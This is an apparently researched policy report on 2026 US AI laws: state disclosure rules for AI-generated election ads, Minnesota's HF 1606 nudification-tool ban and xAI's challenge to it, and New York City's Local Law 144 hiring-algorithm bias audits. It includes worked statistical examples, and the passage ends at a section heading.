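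The disclosure laws differ considerably in what they require. California's AB 2355, which is separate from the two laws Judge Mendez ruled against, requires political committees to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* explains that some states prescribe the exact words and font size, while others give only general guidelines. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

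### What the Wesleyan Media Project counted

The best data come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Its staff followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for deepfakes and other AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking. They covered broadcast television, streaming television and online ads, and took their spending estimates from AdImpact, an ad-tracking company.

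The project published its first results in May (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026) and updated them in September (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026) and October. The October figures below are from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
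|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 15 (ads through October 11) | 220 | over $137 million | 27% |

The 220 ads ran in 34 states. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of them and Democrats for 12%. The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the 2026 total at $187 million and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

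The share of ads with a disclaimer fell as the list grew. About 16 of the first 33 ads had one, compared with about 35 of the next 131 and about 8 of the last 56. These counts are estimated from the percentages. September 4 was 60 days before the election, so the last group probably includes many ads that ran when the most state laws applied. If the laws were working well, disclaimers should have become more common at that point.

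But the project's search methods could explain much of the drop. In May its staff had only just begun checking ads systematically, so the early list relied on news stories and on the disclaimers themselves. AI ads with disclaimers are the easiest to find, so better checking later would add mostly unlabeled ads, even if campaigns had not changed their behavior.

The same problem would distort a comparison between states. Suppose two states each have 100 AI ads, with 40 labeled in the state that has a disclosure law and 10 in the state that doesn't. A tracker that finds every labeled ad but only a third of the unlabeled ones will find 60 ads in the first state and 40 in the second, so the state with the law will appear to have more AI advertising. The labeled share will appear to be 67% in the first state and 25% in the second, a gap of 42 percentage points when the true gap is 30.

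### Comparing states with and without a law

Wesleyan's published figures on labels are national, and no breakdown by state law seems to be public. The project gave Axios counts for two states that have no rule: 10 AI ads in Kansas, which cost about $7 million to air, and three in Missouri, at about $1.5 million. Higginbotham does not report how many of the 13 had labels.

Even a full breakdown would allow only a comparison of the two groups in 2026. Difference-in-differences also requires the share of AI ads that were labeled before the laws, and there were almost no AI ads then.

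An unlabeled AI ad does not necessarily violate state law. Wesleyan counts any use of AI that its staff can identify, which can be as minor as a generated handshake in place of stock footage (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Most state laws cover only deceptive fakes of real people, and many apply only during a set period near an election, according to WashU Law. Many states are also more lenient with obvious satire (Axios, *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026).

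Texas's ban applies only in the last 30 days before an election, so it did not cover six ads that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted almost six months before the midterms. The ads used AI-generated content to mock James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. In one, PolitiFact reports, a lifelike Talarico proclaims that Jesus was "a radical feminist", which Talarico never said.

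Nationally, only 27% of the AI ads Wesleyan counted carried a label. Either the laws covered a small part of those ads, perhaps because most ran in the 19 states without a rule, or many sponsors ignored the laws. Determining which would require checking each ad against the law of the state where it ran.

#### Federal races and broadcasters

Many of the ads concerned seats in Congress, where the reach of state law is uncertain. The Federal Election Campaign Act, the main federal law on campaign money, overrides state law on federal elections. Courts have often read that provision narrowly, but a sponsor could argue that it prevents states from requiring labels on Senate ads. Louisiana's June 2026 disclosure law avoids the question by exempting federal candidates, so it requires no warning on a fake video of a candidate for Congress. Federal law does not require AI labels either. The *AI Ads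 Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would clarify that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another campaign covers AI content.

Television and radio stations can't turn down a candidate's ad for lacking an AI label, because the federal Communications Act bars stations that sell time to a candidate from censoring what the candidate says. Stations can refuse ads from outside groups, which buy a large share of the advertising. These groups accounted for 82% of the spending in the Ohio Senate race, the country's most expensive, in the two weeks to October 11, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). But state law may give stations no reason to refuse these ads. In Wisconsin, the group that runs an unlabeled ad owes a $1,000 penalty, while the broadcaster owes nothing. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University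 of Wisconsin, told PBS Wisconsin that such rules are "extremely hard to police" because a station cannot be sure that an ad used AI.

#### Labels without a law, and laws without random assignment

Online platforms label some ads regardless of state law. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have disclosure rules for political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, but some ads still go unlabeled. The Texas Tribune (2026) found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label on a parody that showed President Trump as a baby, but no disclosure on a fake video from Senator John Cornyn that showed a rival, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a show dog. To the extent that these rules work, they increase labeling in Kansas as well as in Michigan, which makes state laws look less effective.

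States also choose whether to pass a law, and they may do so because they expect AI ads. A state with a close race coming up has more reason to act, and it will attract more ads of every kind. In Louisiana's Republican Senate primary in 2026, an ad showed one of the candidates busing undocumented immigrants to polling places. The legislature passed its disclosure law the same year. Someone comparing states could easily read this sequence backwards, as a law that failed to prevent AI ads. (The new law would not cover that ad anyway, since it exempts federal races.)

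Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that Republicans make more AI ads because their voters view the technology more favorably. If Republican sponsors also label their ads at a different rate than Democrats, a gap between two groups of states may reflect which party advertised more in each.

### How large an effect the data could show

Suppose someone did sort the 220 ads by state law and found 110 in each group, with about 30% labeled. The standard error measures how far the gap between the groups would typically stray from its true value by chance. Here it is

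√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/110 + 1/110)) ≈ 0.062

or about 6 percentage points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which at the standard 5% significance level requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error. That comes to roughly 17 points. A law that raised the labeled share from 30% to 40% would be a fair success, and this test would miss it about two times in three.

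The true split is probably less even, because most states have a law. With 160 ads in one group and 60 in the other, the gap would have to be about 19 points.

Detecting an effect is even harder because sponsors run several ads each. A group that labels one of its ads will probably label the others, so the six Talarico ads are closer to one decision than to six. If all 110 ads came in batches of five that were either all labeled or all unlabeled, they would represent only 22 decisions, and the gap would have to reach almost 39 points to be detectable. The effect of a law that nearly everyone obeyed would still be detectable, but that of a moderately useful law would not.

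### Complaints and penalties

The best-known complaint of the year concerned Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. His campaign ran a 43-second ad in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, talk while walking through a park, in a conversation that makes both look bad. The ad discloses in small text that Blakeman's campaign paid for it, but not that it uses AI, which New York law requires political communications to disclose. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. The complaint was still only an allegation when Goldin (2026) described it for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* on September 25, less than six weeks before the election.

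Oregon's Secretary of State opened an investigation into whether Jonathan Lockwood broke the state's two-year-old disclosure law by posting many AI videos on social media while running for Congress. Lockwood lost the Republican primary in May, and the investigation was still open in July (OPB, 2026). Any penalty would come too late to affect the primary, but the case could set a precedent on whether a state may apply such a law to a federal candidate.

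Hermani (2026) reports in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* that AI ads had led to just one campaign finance complaint in Michigan by mid-July. One ad that clearly complied with the law came from Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor. It showed him driving a tractor toward a fallen Governor Gretchen Whitmer. At the end, an AI copy of Dana Nessel, the state's Democratic attorney general, explained that Michigan law required her to say the video was AI-generated and that it "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur". Mendez had worried that a mandatory disclaimer would ruin a joke, but Nesbitt turned his disclaimer into another joke, and it does not seem to have softened the ad.

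Texas had the most serious case, because its law carries criminal penalties. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick's campaign ran AI-generated ads that showed his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September. Texas bans such ads within 30 days of an election, and Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" but later removed the ads. The law may have prompted the removal, but the campaign could also have decided that the ads were attracting unwelcome attention, or moved on to new ones.

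Some candidates sent lawyers' letters about AI ads. In Wisconsin, which has a disclosure law, the Democrat Rebecca Cooke told Representative Derrick Van Orden to stop posting AI videos that showed her saying things she hadn't said. He replied with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist". In North Carolina, which has no such law, the Democrat Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to state senator Michael Lee about his AI ads. Candidates can threaten to sue under older laws, such as defamation law, whether or not their state has a disclosure law, so the letters are weak evidence that disclosure laws changed anything.

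None of these disputes had led to a fine or conviction when reporters described them, and Montana's regulator cleared the altered flyers only after the primary. Such delays matter because a penalty imposed after the vote cannot undo the ad's effect, and a campaign can plan for the penalty.

A fine may also be too small to matter. The advertisers in Wesleyan's October count spent an average of about $620,000 to air each ad, roughly 600 times Wisconsin's penalty. Louisiana sets fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation involving campaign calls that use an undisclosed AI copy of a public figure's voice. Its law on ads is harsher and allows up to two years in prison for someone who leaves out a required warning and is found to have damaged a candidate's reputation or deceived voters. But local district attorneys generally decide whether to prosecute, and they may be reluctant to charge a politician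 during a campaign.

### What labels do to viewers

Even if every campaign complied, labels would help voters only if they changed what voters believe. Brennen, the New York University researcher cited above, told Michigan Public (2026) that he was not sure AI-specific laws make much difference. He said that political ads seldom change minds about candidates and that voters typically don't notice the labels.

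Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. All of them made people less likely to believe the claim in the post. But labels that only identified the image as AI-generated, the kind most state laws require, had little effect on people's stated willingness to share it or otherwise engage with it. The experiments measured stated intentions about social media posts, so they do not show how labels on television ads affect votes.

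Labels can also make people doubt true information. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. In a campaign, a broad law like California's could therefore make people doubt an accurate ad with a generated background. A narrow law that covers only fakes of real people avoids most of this problem but leaves more AI ads unlabeled.

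A viewer who knows that a video is fake may still hold it against the person in it. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this by showing participants deepfakes of people confessing to crimes or other wrongdoing. A warning reduced the videos' influence, but many participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging guilt. Walker reports that Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, makes the same point about campaign ads. If she is right, a sponsor can obey a disclosure law and still get much of the fake's benefit.

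The label may still hurt the sponsor. In a 2024 experiment, Brennen and colleagues showed people ads by fictional candidates, some with disclaimers based on the wording in Michigan's and Florida's laws. The disclaimers lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who made the ad, mainly when it was an attack ad. The effect is probably smaller for a well-known politician, since viewers of a fictional candidate have little else to go on. But it is consistent with an October poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood describes. In that poll, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate.

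Campaigns have a reason to leave the label off, because a candidate who complies admits to something nearly all voters dislike, while a rival who ignores the law risks a small fine after the election. Disclosure laws therefore depend heavily on enforcement, and a state that rarely enforces its law mainly penalizes the candidates who obey it.

The wording of the label could also matter. If warnings about deception work better than notes that AI was used, states have a reason to require them, but a court is unlikely to let a state force candidates to call their own ads misleading. Michigan's sentence about speech and conduct "that did not occur" may be a workable compromise, because viewers learn from it that the scene is false and the sponsor can hardly dispute that.

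## Minnesota's ban on tools that make nude images of real people

Most state laws on sexual deepfakes punish the person who shares an image. In 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban the tools that make such images. Its law, HF 1606, took effect on August 1. The company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on free speech grounds, and a federal appeals court put the law on hold on October 2. No court has decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

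### What HF 1606 bans

HF 1606 applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software that lets users "nudify" someone with AI. It covers images that show an intimate part not visible in the original photo or video of an identifiable person, and that are so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. The law exempts tools that require real technical or artistic skill from the user, such as Photoshop.

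A provider can owe a penalty of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. Liability is strict, so a provider can owe the penalty even if it forbade the image, tried to block it and never knew that a user had made it. The consent of the person in the picture makes no difference.

The House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). Legislators had heard from three women whose trusted friend had turned photos of them and dozens of other women into pornography. He took one of the pictures from a private Facebook account.

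The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers real and AI-made intimate images, but, like most state laws, it deals with what happens after someone has made them.

| | Typical state law | Take It Down Act | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares the image | The person who shares it, and platforms that host it | The provider of the tool |
| For what | Sharing without consent | Sharing without consent, or failing to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Letting a user make the image |
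| Does consent matter? | Yes | Yes | No |

Laws against sharing fake nude images generally do not cover someone who makes an image and keeps it. Enforcing them also requires finding the image and identifying a person the state can prosecute. More than half of victims do not know who made the images of them, according to testimony quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The state argues that relying on such laws contains the harm instead of stopping it at its source.

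### The Grok images

In late December 2025, the social network X let its users edit photos with Grok in one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the next 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualized" is broader than "nude", so the estimate does not show how many of the images would have broken Minnesota's law.

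Other states had to rely on existing laws. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and 35 attorneys general wrote to the company jointly. That month, Grok's operators promised to stop people from editing photos of real people in revealing clothing in places where this is illegal, according to Fortune (2026). Governments around the world were also pressing the company, so pressure from the states was only part of the reason. Because the promise applies only where such editing is illegal, it gives each state a reason to ban it.

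Five children also brought a class action over Grok images, and two Arkansas families sued over images of their daughters. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. That is much more than any single fine under HF 1606, which suggests that ordinary lawsuits can also put heavy pressure on a large provider. Lawsuits are less useful against an anonymous website with no assets in the United States.

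### *X.AI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims. X had relied on Section 230 against the election deepfake laws in California and Minnesota, but that argument would be harder to make here because Grok generates the image itself.

xAI mainly argues that the law is overbroad. A court can strike down a whole law for overbreadth if it forbids a lot of protected speech compared with the speech it may validly forbid. xAI accepts that Minnesota has a compelling interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent, but argues that the law also covers satire, pictures of shirtless men and images made with the subject's consent. Gizmodo reports that one of the company's examples is a picture of Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker and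 former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He explained in *Order* (Frank, 2026) that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. He cited the ruling against Kohls and Franson in the Minnesota election deepfake case. By comparison, the challengers of the state's ban on prediction markets, which had the same starting date, filed their suits by June 3 and got a ruling before August.

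On August 18 the US Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws, filed a statement of interest, a way for the federal government to give a court its views without joining the case. The department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no side on the injunction (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*). A state law is not preempted just because it goes further than federal law, and the Take It Down Act does not regulate tools.

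Frank denied a preliminary injunction on September 4. He held that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later ruling or payment could not repair. He wrote that the company would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the public interest strongly favored the state. He called the constitutional issues complex and did not say who was likely to win on them. xAI appealed the same day, and Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

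The Eighth Circuit granted that request on October 2. xAI had told the court that it did not delay and that Grok already has "rigorous protections" against such images, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order is one sentence long and gives no reasons. The judges may think xAI will win on free speech, or they may only disagree with Frank about the delay. In February the same court had counted Franson's delay against her, but she had waited 16 months.

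Providers other than xAI may still have to obey the law, although news reports describe all of it as paused. xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself, and since *Trump v. CASA* federal judges have had little power to protect anyone who did not sue.

### Whether the ban covers lawful images

Minnesota first argues that HF 1606 regulates a product feature rather than speech. The state compares nudification software to lock picks and to programs that break the copy protection on DVDs, which Congress has restricted. If the court agrees, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows a law to burden some speech if it serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

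The obvious weakness in this argument is that nobody can tell whether Grok broke Minnesota's law without looking at the picture it made, whereas a lock pick's legality doesn't depend on what is behind the door. Courts usually treat rules that depend on what a picture shows as restrictions on content, which face strict scrutiny. The state replies that a law can require officials to look at speech without targeting its message, and that nudity in itself expresses no idea.

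The state also argues that xAI cannot speak for its users, because the company bans them from making nudes and has sued some who did. That is a fair point about users who want to make nude images of their classmates, but it is less convincing for users who want to make a sumo picture, since xAI would like to sell them that service.

The attorney general's brief is inconsistent on satire. In it, the attorney general claims that the law fully exempts parody, because nobody would take a parody for a real picture, but also suggests that a satirist who wanted to fake a male politician as a shirtless strongman could use Photoshop instead, a workaround that would be unnecessary if the exemption covered the image. The law's wording allows either reading, because a viewer can know that two governors never wrestled and still believe that the bare chest is Christie's. California similarly could not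 give the court a consistent account of whether its law covered the Harris parody.

The law also covers more than nudes. Its definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, as the law professor Jeff Kosseff points out in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*. The state says that a provider would break the law by altering a photo of a fully clothed man to put him in a Speedo. It defends this on grounds of dignity, because the man, unlike a swimmer, did not choose to be seen that way. The argument makes sense for a private person, but the law would also restrict a lot of harmless editing.

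Consent is probably the hardest problem for the state, because the ban does not exempt people who agree to be depicted. The state argues that adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take one, so they lose only a particular tool. That may be enough under intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny the state would have to explain why it could not add an exemption. One practical reason is that software cannot easily check whether the person in a photo gave permission. In a study cited in the legislative record, fewer than half of "nudify" apps even asked about consent. The state could still require providers to verify the identity of someone who wants to edit their own picture, though this would create a new privacy risk.

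Strict liability makes each of these problems worse. A company that faces half a million dollars for every image its filters miss will block many lawful pictures or withdraw the feature. According to Kosseff, xAI sees "no business case" for offering it in Minnesota under this law. A defense for companies that take reasonable precautions would reduce this pressure, but it would also let them contest liability every time a filter failed.

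xAI may nevertheless lose its broad challenge for lack of evidence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required challengers who attack a whole law to compare its lawful and unlawful applications. xAI has offered examples of lawful pictures but no count of them. For 2026 alone, though, it reported 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. These figures do not measure how often HF 1606 would apply, but they favor the state as long as xAI has nothing to set against them.

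### Why courts may treat private nudes differently from political fakes

Political deepfakes concern public debate, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, while a fake nude of a private person adds little to any debate. For this reason, Kosseff thinks Minnesota has a better case than California had.

Counter-speech is also a poor remedy for sexual images, though its availability helped to defeat California's AB 2839. A candidate can answer a false video and may change voters' minds, but a woman who proves that a nude is fake has still lost control over how her body is shown, and many of the people who look at it never thought it was real. Under Justice Breyer's concurrence in *Alvarez*, a law against falsehoods is more likely to be upheld when it is tied to a specific harm, and the harm here is easy to identify.

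Pictures of children are even easier to ban, because the Constitution does not protect child pornography made with real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court protected wholly computer-generated images. It did not rule on pictures made by altering photos of real children, but noted that these involve real children's interests.

For adults, Minnesota relies on *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the state's supreme court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The court applied strict scrutiny and did not hold that such images are unprotected speech. The law survived partly because it was narrow, requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant shared the image intentionally and knew or should have known that the person had not agreed. HF 1606 has no such limits, so *Casillas* helps the state show that its goal is important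 more than it helps justify the means.

### What changed in Minnesota

HF 1606 led xAI to change Grok. The company told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added limits to its image generator, Grok Imagine, that apply only there. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI's moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users rose by more than 10%. No other provider seems to have published comparable figures.

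People in Minnesota got a different version of Grok than people in Wisconsin did, which is unusually helpful for measuring the law's effect.

However, the 10% figure is hard to interpret on its own. If moderation also rose by 6% in other states over the same weeks, difference-in-differences would attribute only about 4 percentage points to the law. It is also unclear what xAI blocked. Its policies already prohibited nudifying real people, so the additional blocked prompts were either forbidden requests that its filters used to miss or lawful ones that it now refused out of caution. Catching more forbidden requests would be a success for the law, while refusing lawful ones would support xAI's case against it. Someone independent of the company could settle this by sorting a sample of the blocked prompts.

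The court order created a second opportunity to study the limits. If xAI removed them in Minnesota after October 2, researchers could check whether harmful images fell in August and rose again in October. A scandal or a new school year might explain one of those changes, but is less likely to explain both. The date of a court order is also closer to random than the date of a law. But the limits may have lasted only two months, which gave victims little time to discover and report images.

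Data from Grok alone could make the law look more effective than it was, because people can use other sites to make nude images. The legislative record mentions 16 such sites that had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. A fall in requests to Grok would mean little if visits to those sites from Minnesota rose by as much. Companies that estimate web traffic could check for such a rise, though some users hide their location with a virtual private network.

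The law aims to protect victims, but xAI's limits depend on where the user is, so a man in Iowa could still make a fake nude of a woman in Minneapolis. But many victims know the person who made the images, as the three women who testified did, and schools have reported boys making them of classmates. People who know each other tend to live in the same state, so a state ban could protect many residents even though people in other states can still make the images.

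The best outcome to study would be how many Minnesotans become victims compared with people elsewhere, but no public source tracks this well. Reports to the national clearinghouse cover only children, and they rise when companies search harder. Police and schools learn about a small share of cases. Minnesota does not seem to have announced any penalty under HF 1606 before the pause, and the Take It Down Act does not require platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive. A regular survey asking teenagers in several states whether anyone had made a fake nude of them would be more useful than any of these records.

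## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an outsider test it for bias and to post the results online. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law thus requires employers to publish data on their compliance, whereas Minnesota's ban on nudification tools left researchers with little public data on whether companies complied.

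New York City has more residents than most states, and researchers and auditors have studied compliance with its law more closely than with any state's rule on automated decisions. The broader state rules are newer. Illinois's requirement to notify people about AI in employment decisions took effect in January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), and Colorado has also adopted notice requirements.

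### What Local Law 144 requires

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers. An employer may use an automated decision tool in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

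These duties apply to jobs at an office in the city, even part-time, and to remote jobs attached to such an office. They cover software that screens applicants early on or helps make the final choice, but not software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. A tool can therefore influence who hears about a job without being audited.

Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor. The vendor may arrange an audit, but only the employer has a legal duty to make sure one takes place. The auditor cannot work for either company or have a financial interest in either one. The city does not keep a list of approved auditors.

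Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool does badly in the audit can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. DCWP requires employers only to give candidates instructions for requesting an accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out of the software. A candidate who simply distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere.

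Penalties range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). Each day can count as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the yearly maximum at $547,500. That figure assumes one violation a day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

#### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses techniques such as machine learning or statistical modeling to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

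Suppose two companies rent the same program for scoring résumés, and both base 30% of their decision on an interview. The first company bases 40% on the score and 30% on experience, while the second bases 30% on the score and 40% on experience. Only the first company needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers it, and an applicant cannot see the weights.

### The impact ratio

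The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 75 of 250 men, the rates are 20% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline used in federal employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio would have been 0.8 if the tool had selected 48 women. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but it sets no minimum.

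The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. The tool may score women's experience too low, or a smaller share of the women than of the men who applied may have had a license that the job requires. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers, since even a program that selected people at random would have a ratio close to 1.

Combining data from different jobs can also produce a misleading ratio. DCWP lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of positions. The 450 applicants in the example could have applied for two jobs:

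| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 12 of 120 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 28 of 80 (35%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 40 of 200 (20%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 0.67 |

The tool treats women and men alike in each job, but more of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. Pooling results across jobs can also hide a real gap, if women applicants fare worse than men for one job and better for another.

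Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. Under the city's rules, audits of these tools compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, both groups' scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and men average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 46% of women and 54% of men score above the median, for a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, it will interview about 8.3% of the women and 11.7% of the men, for a ratio of 0.70. The published ratio would be above the four-fifths guideline even though the ratio for actual interviews is below it.

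The ratio is also less reliable when there are few applicants. With 450 applicants, a gap as large as the one between 20% and 30% would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. With 8 of 40 women and 15 of 50 men, the ratio is still 0.67, but a gap that size would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the ratio is often missing for the smallest groups, such as Native Americans. The law does not require figures on age or disability.

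Auditors also have a lot of freedom. They can exclude some historical data, such as certain time periods, if they disclose the exclusion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

### How many employers published an audit

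Wright and colleagues made the best early attempt to measure compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They also checked the employers' pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then verified the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

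| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the employers had published an audit report, and 3% had posted a notice. Only 11 had done both.

The 5% figure may be too high for employers in general. In a pilot study, the researchers had found 14 employers with audit reports, and they added those employers to the pool of 511 from which they drew the 391 at random. If all 14 were still in the pool, about 11 would have ended up in the sample, so more than half of the 18 reports may have come from employers the researchers already knew about. Most of the other employers in the pool had recently hired Cornell graduates or ran well-known internship programs, so the sample provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The count of notices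 may be too low, because employers can send them by email and the students did not submit applications.

A missing audit report does not prove a violation. The employer might not use hiring software, might use it in a way the law does not cover, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden the report deep in its website or never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. They could count the employers that complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

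The reports were also of little use to job seekers. Students clicked through an average of 19 pages while looking for an audit report, and only 31% of the documents they identified as audit reports actually were. Diversity statements, privacy notices and financial audits were easy to mistake for them. None of the audit reports explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

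### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 through June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports.

DCWP had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some concerned the quality of the bias audit or its data, and others concerned the auditor's independence or how the company had posted the results. They write for DCI, which sells bias audits and so benefits when employers worry about enforcement.

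The auditors called the 17 problems potential violations because nobody had fully investigated them, and one company may have had several, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 companies came from lists of published bias audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so all of them had at least tried to comply. The findings give reason to doubt the quality of published audits and DCWP's ability to check them, but they can't be used to estimate how many other employers ignored the law.

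Part of the reason was a lack of expertise. DCWP's commissioner at the time told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). DCWP could have asked the city's technology office for help, but the auditors found it did not when it reviewed the companies. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook.

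#### Complaints that never arrived

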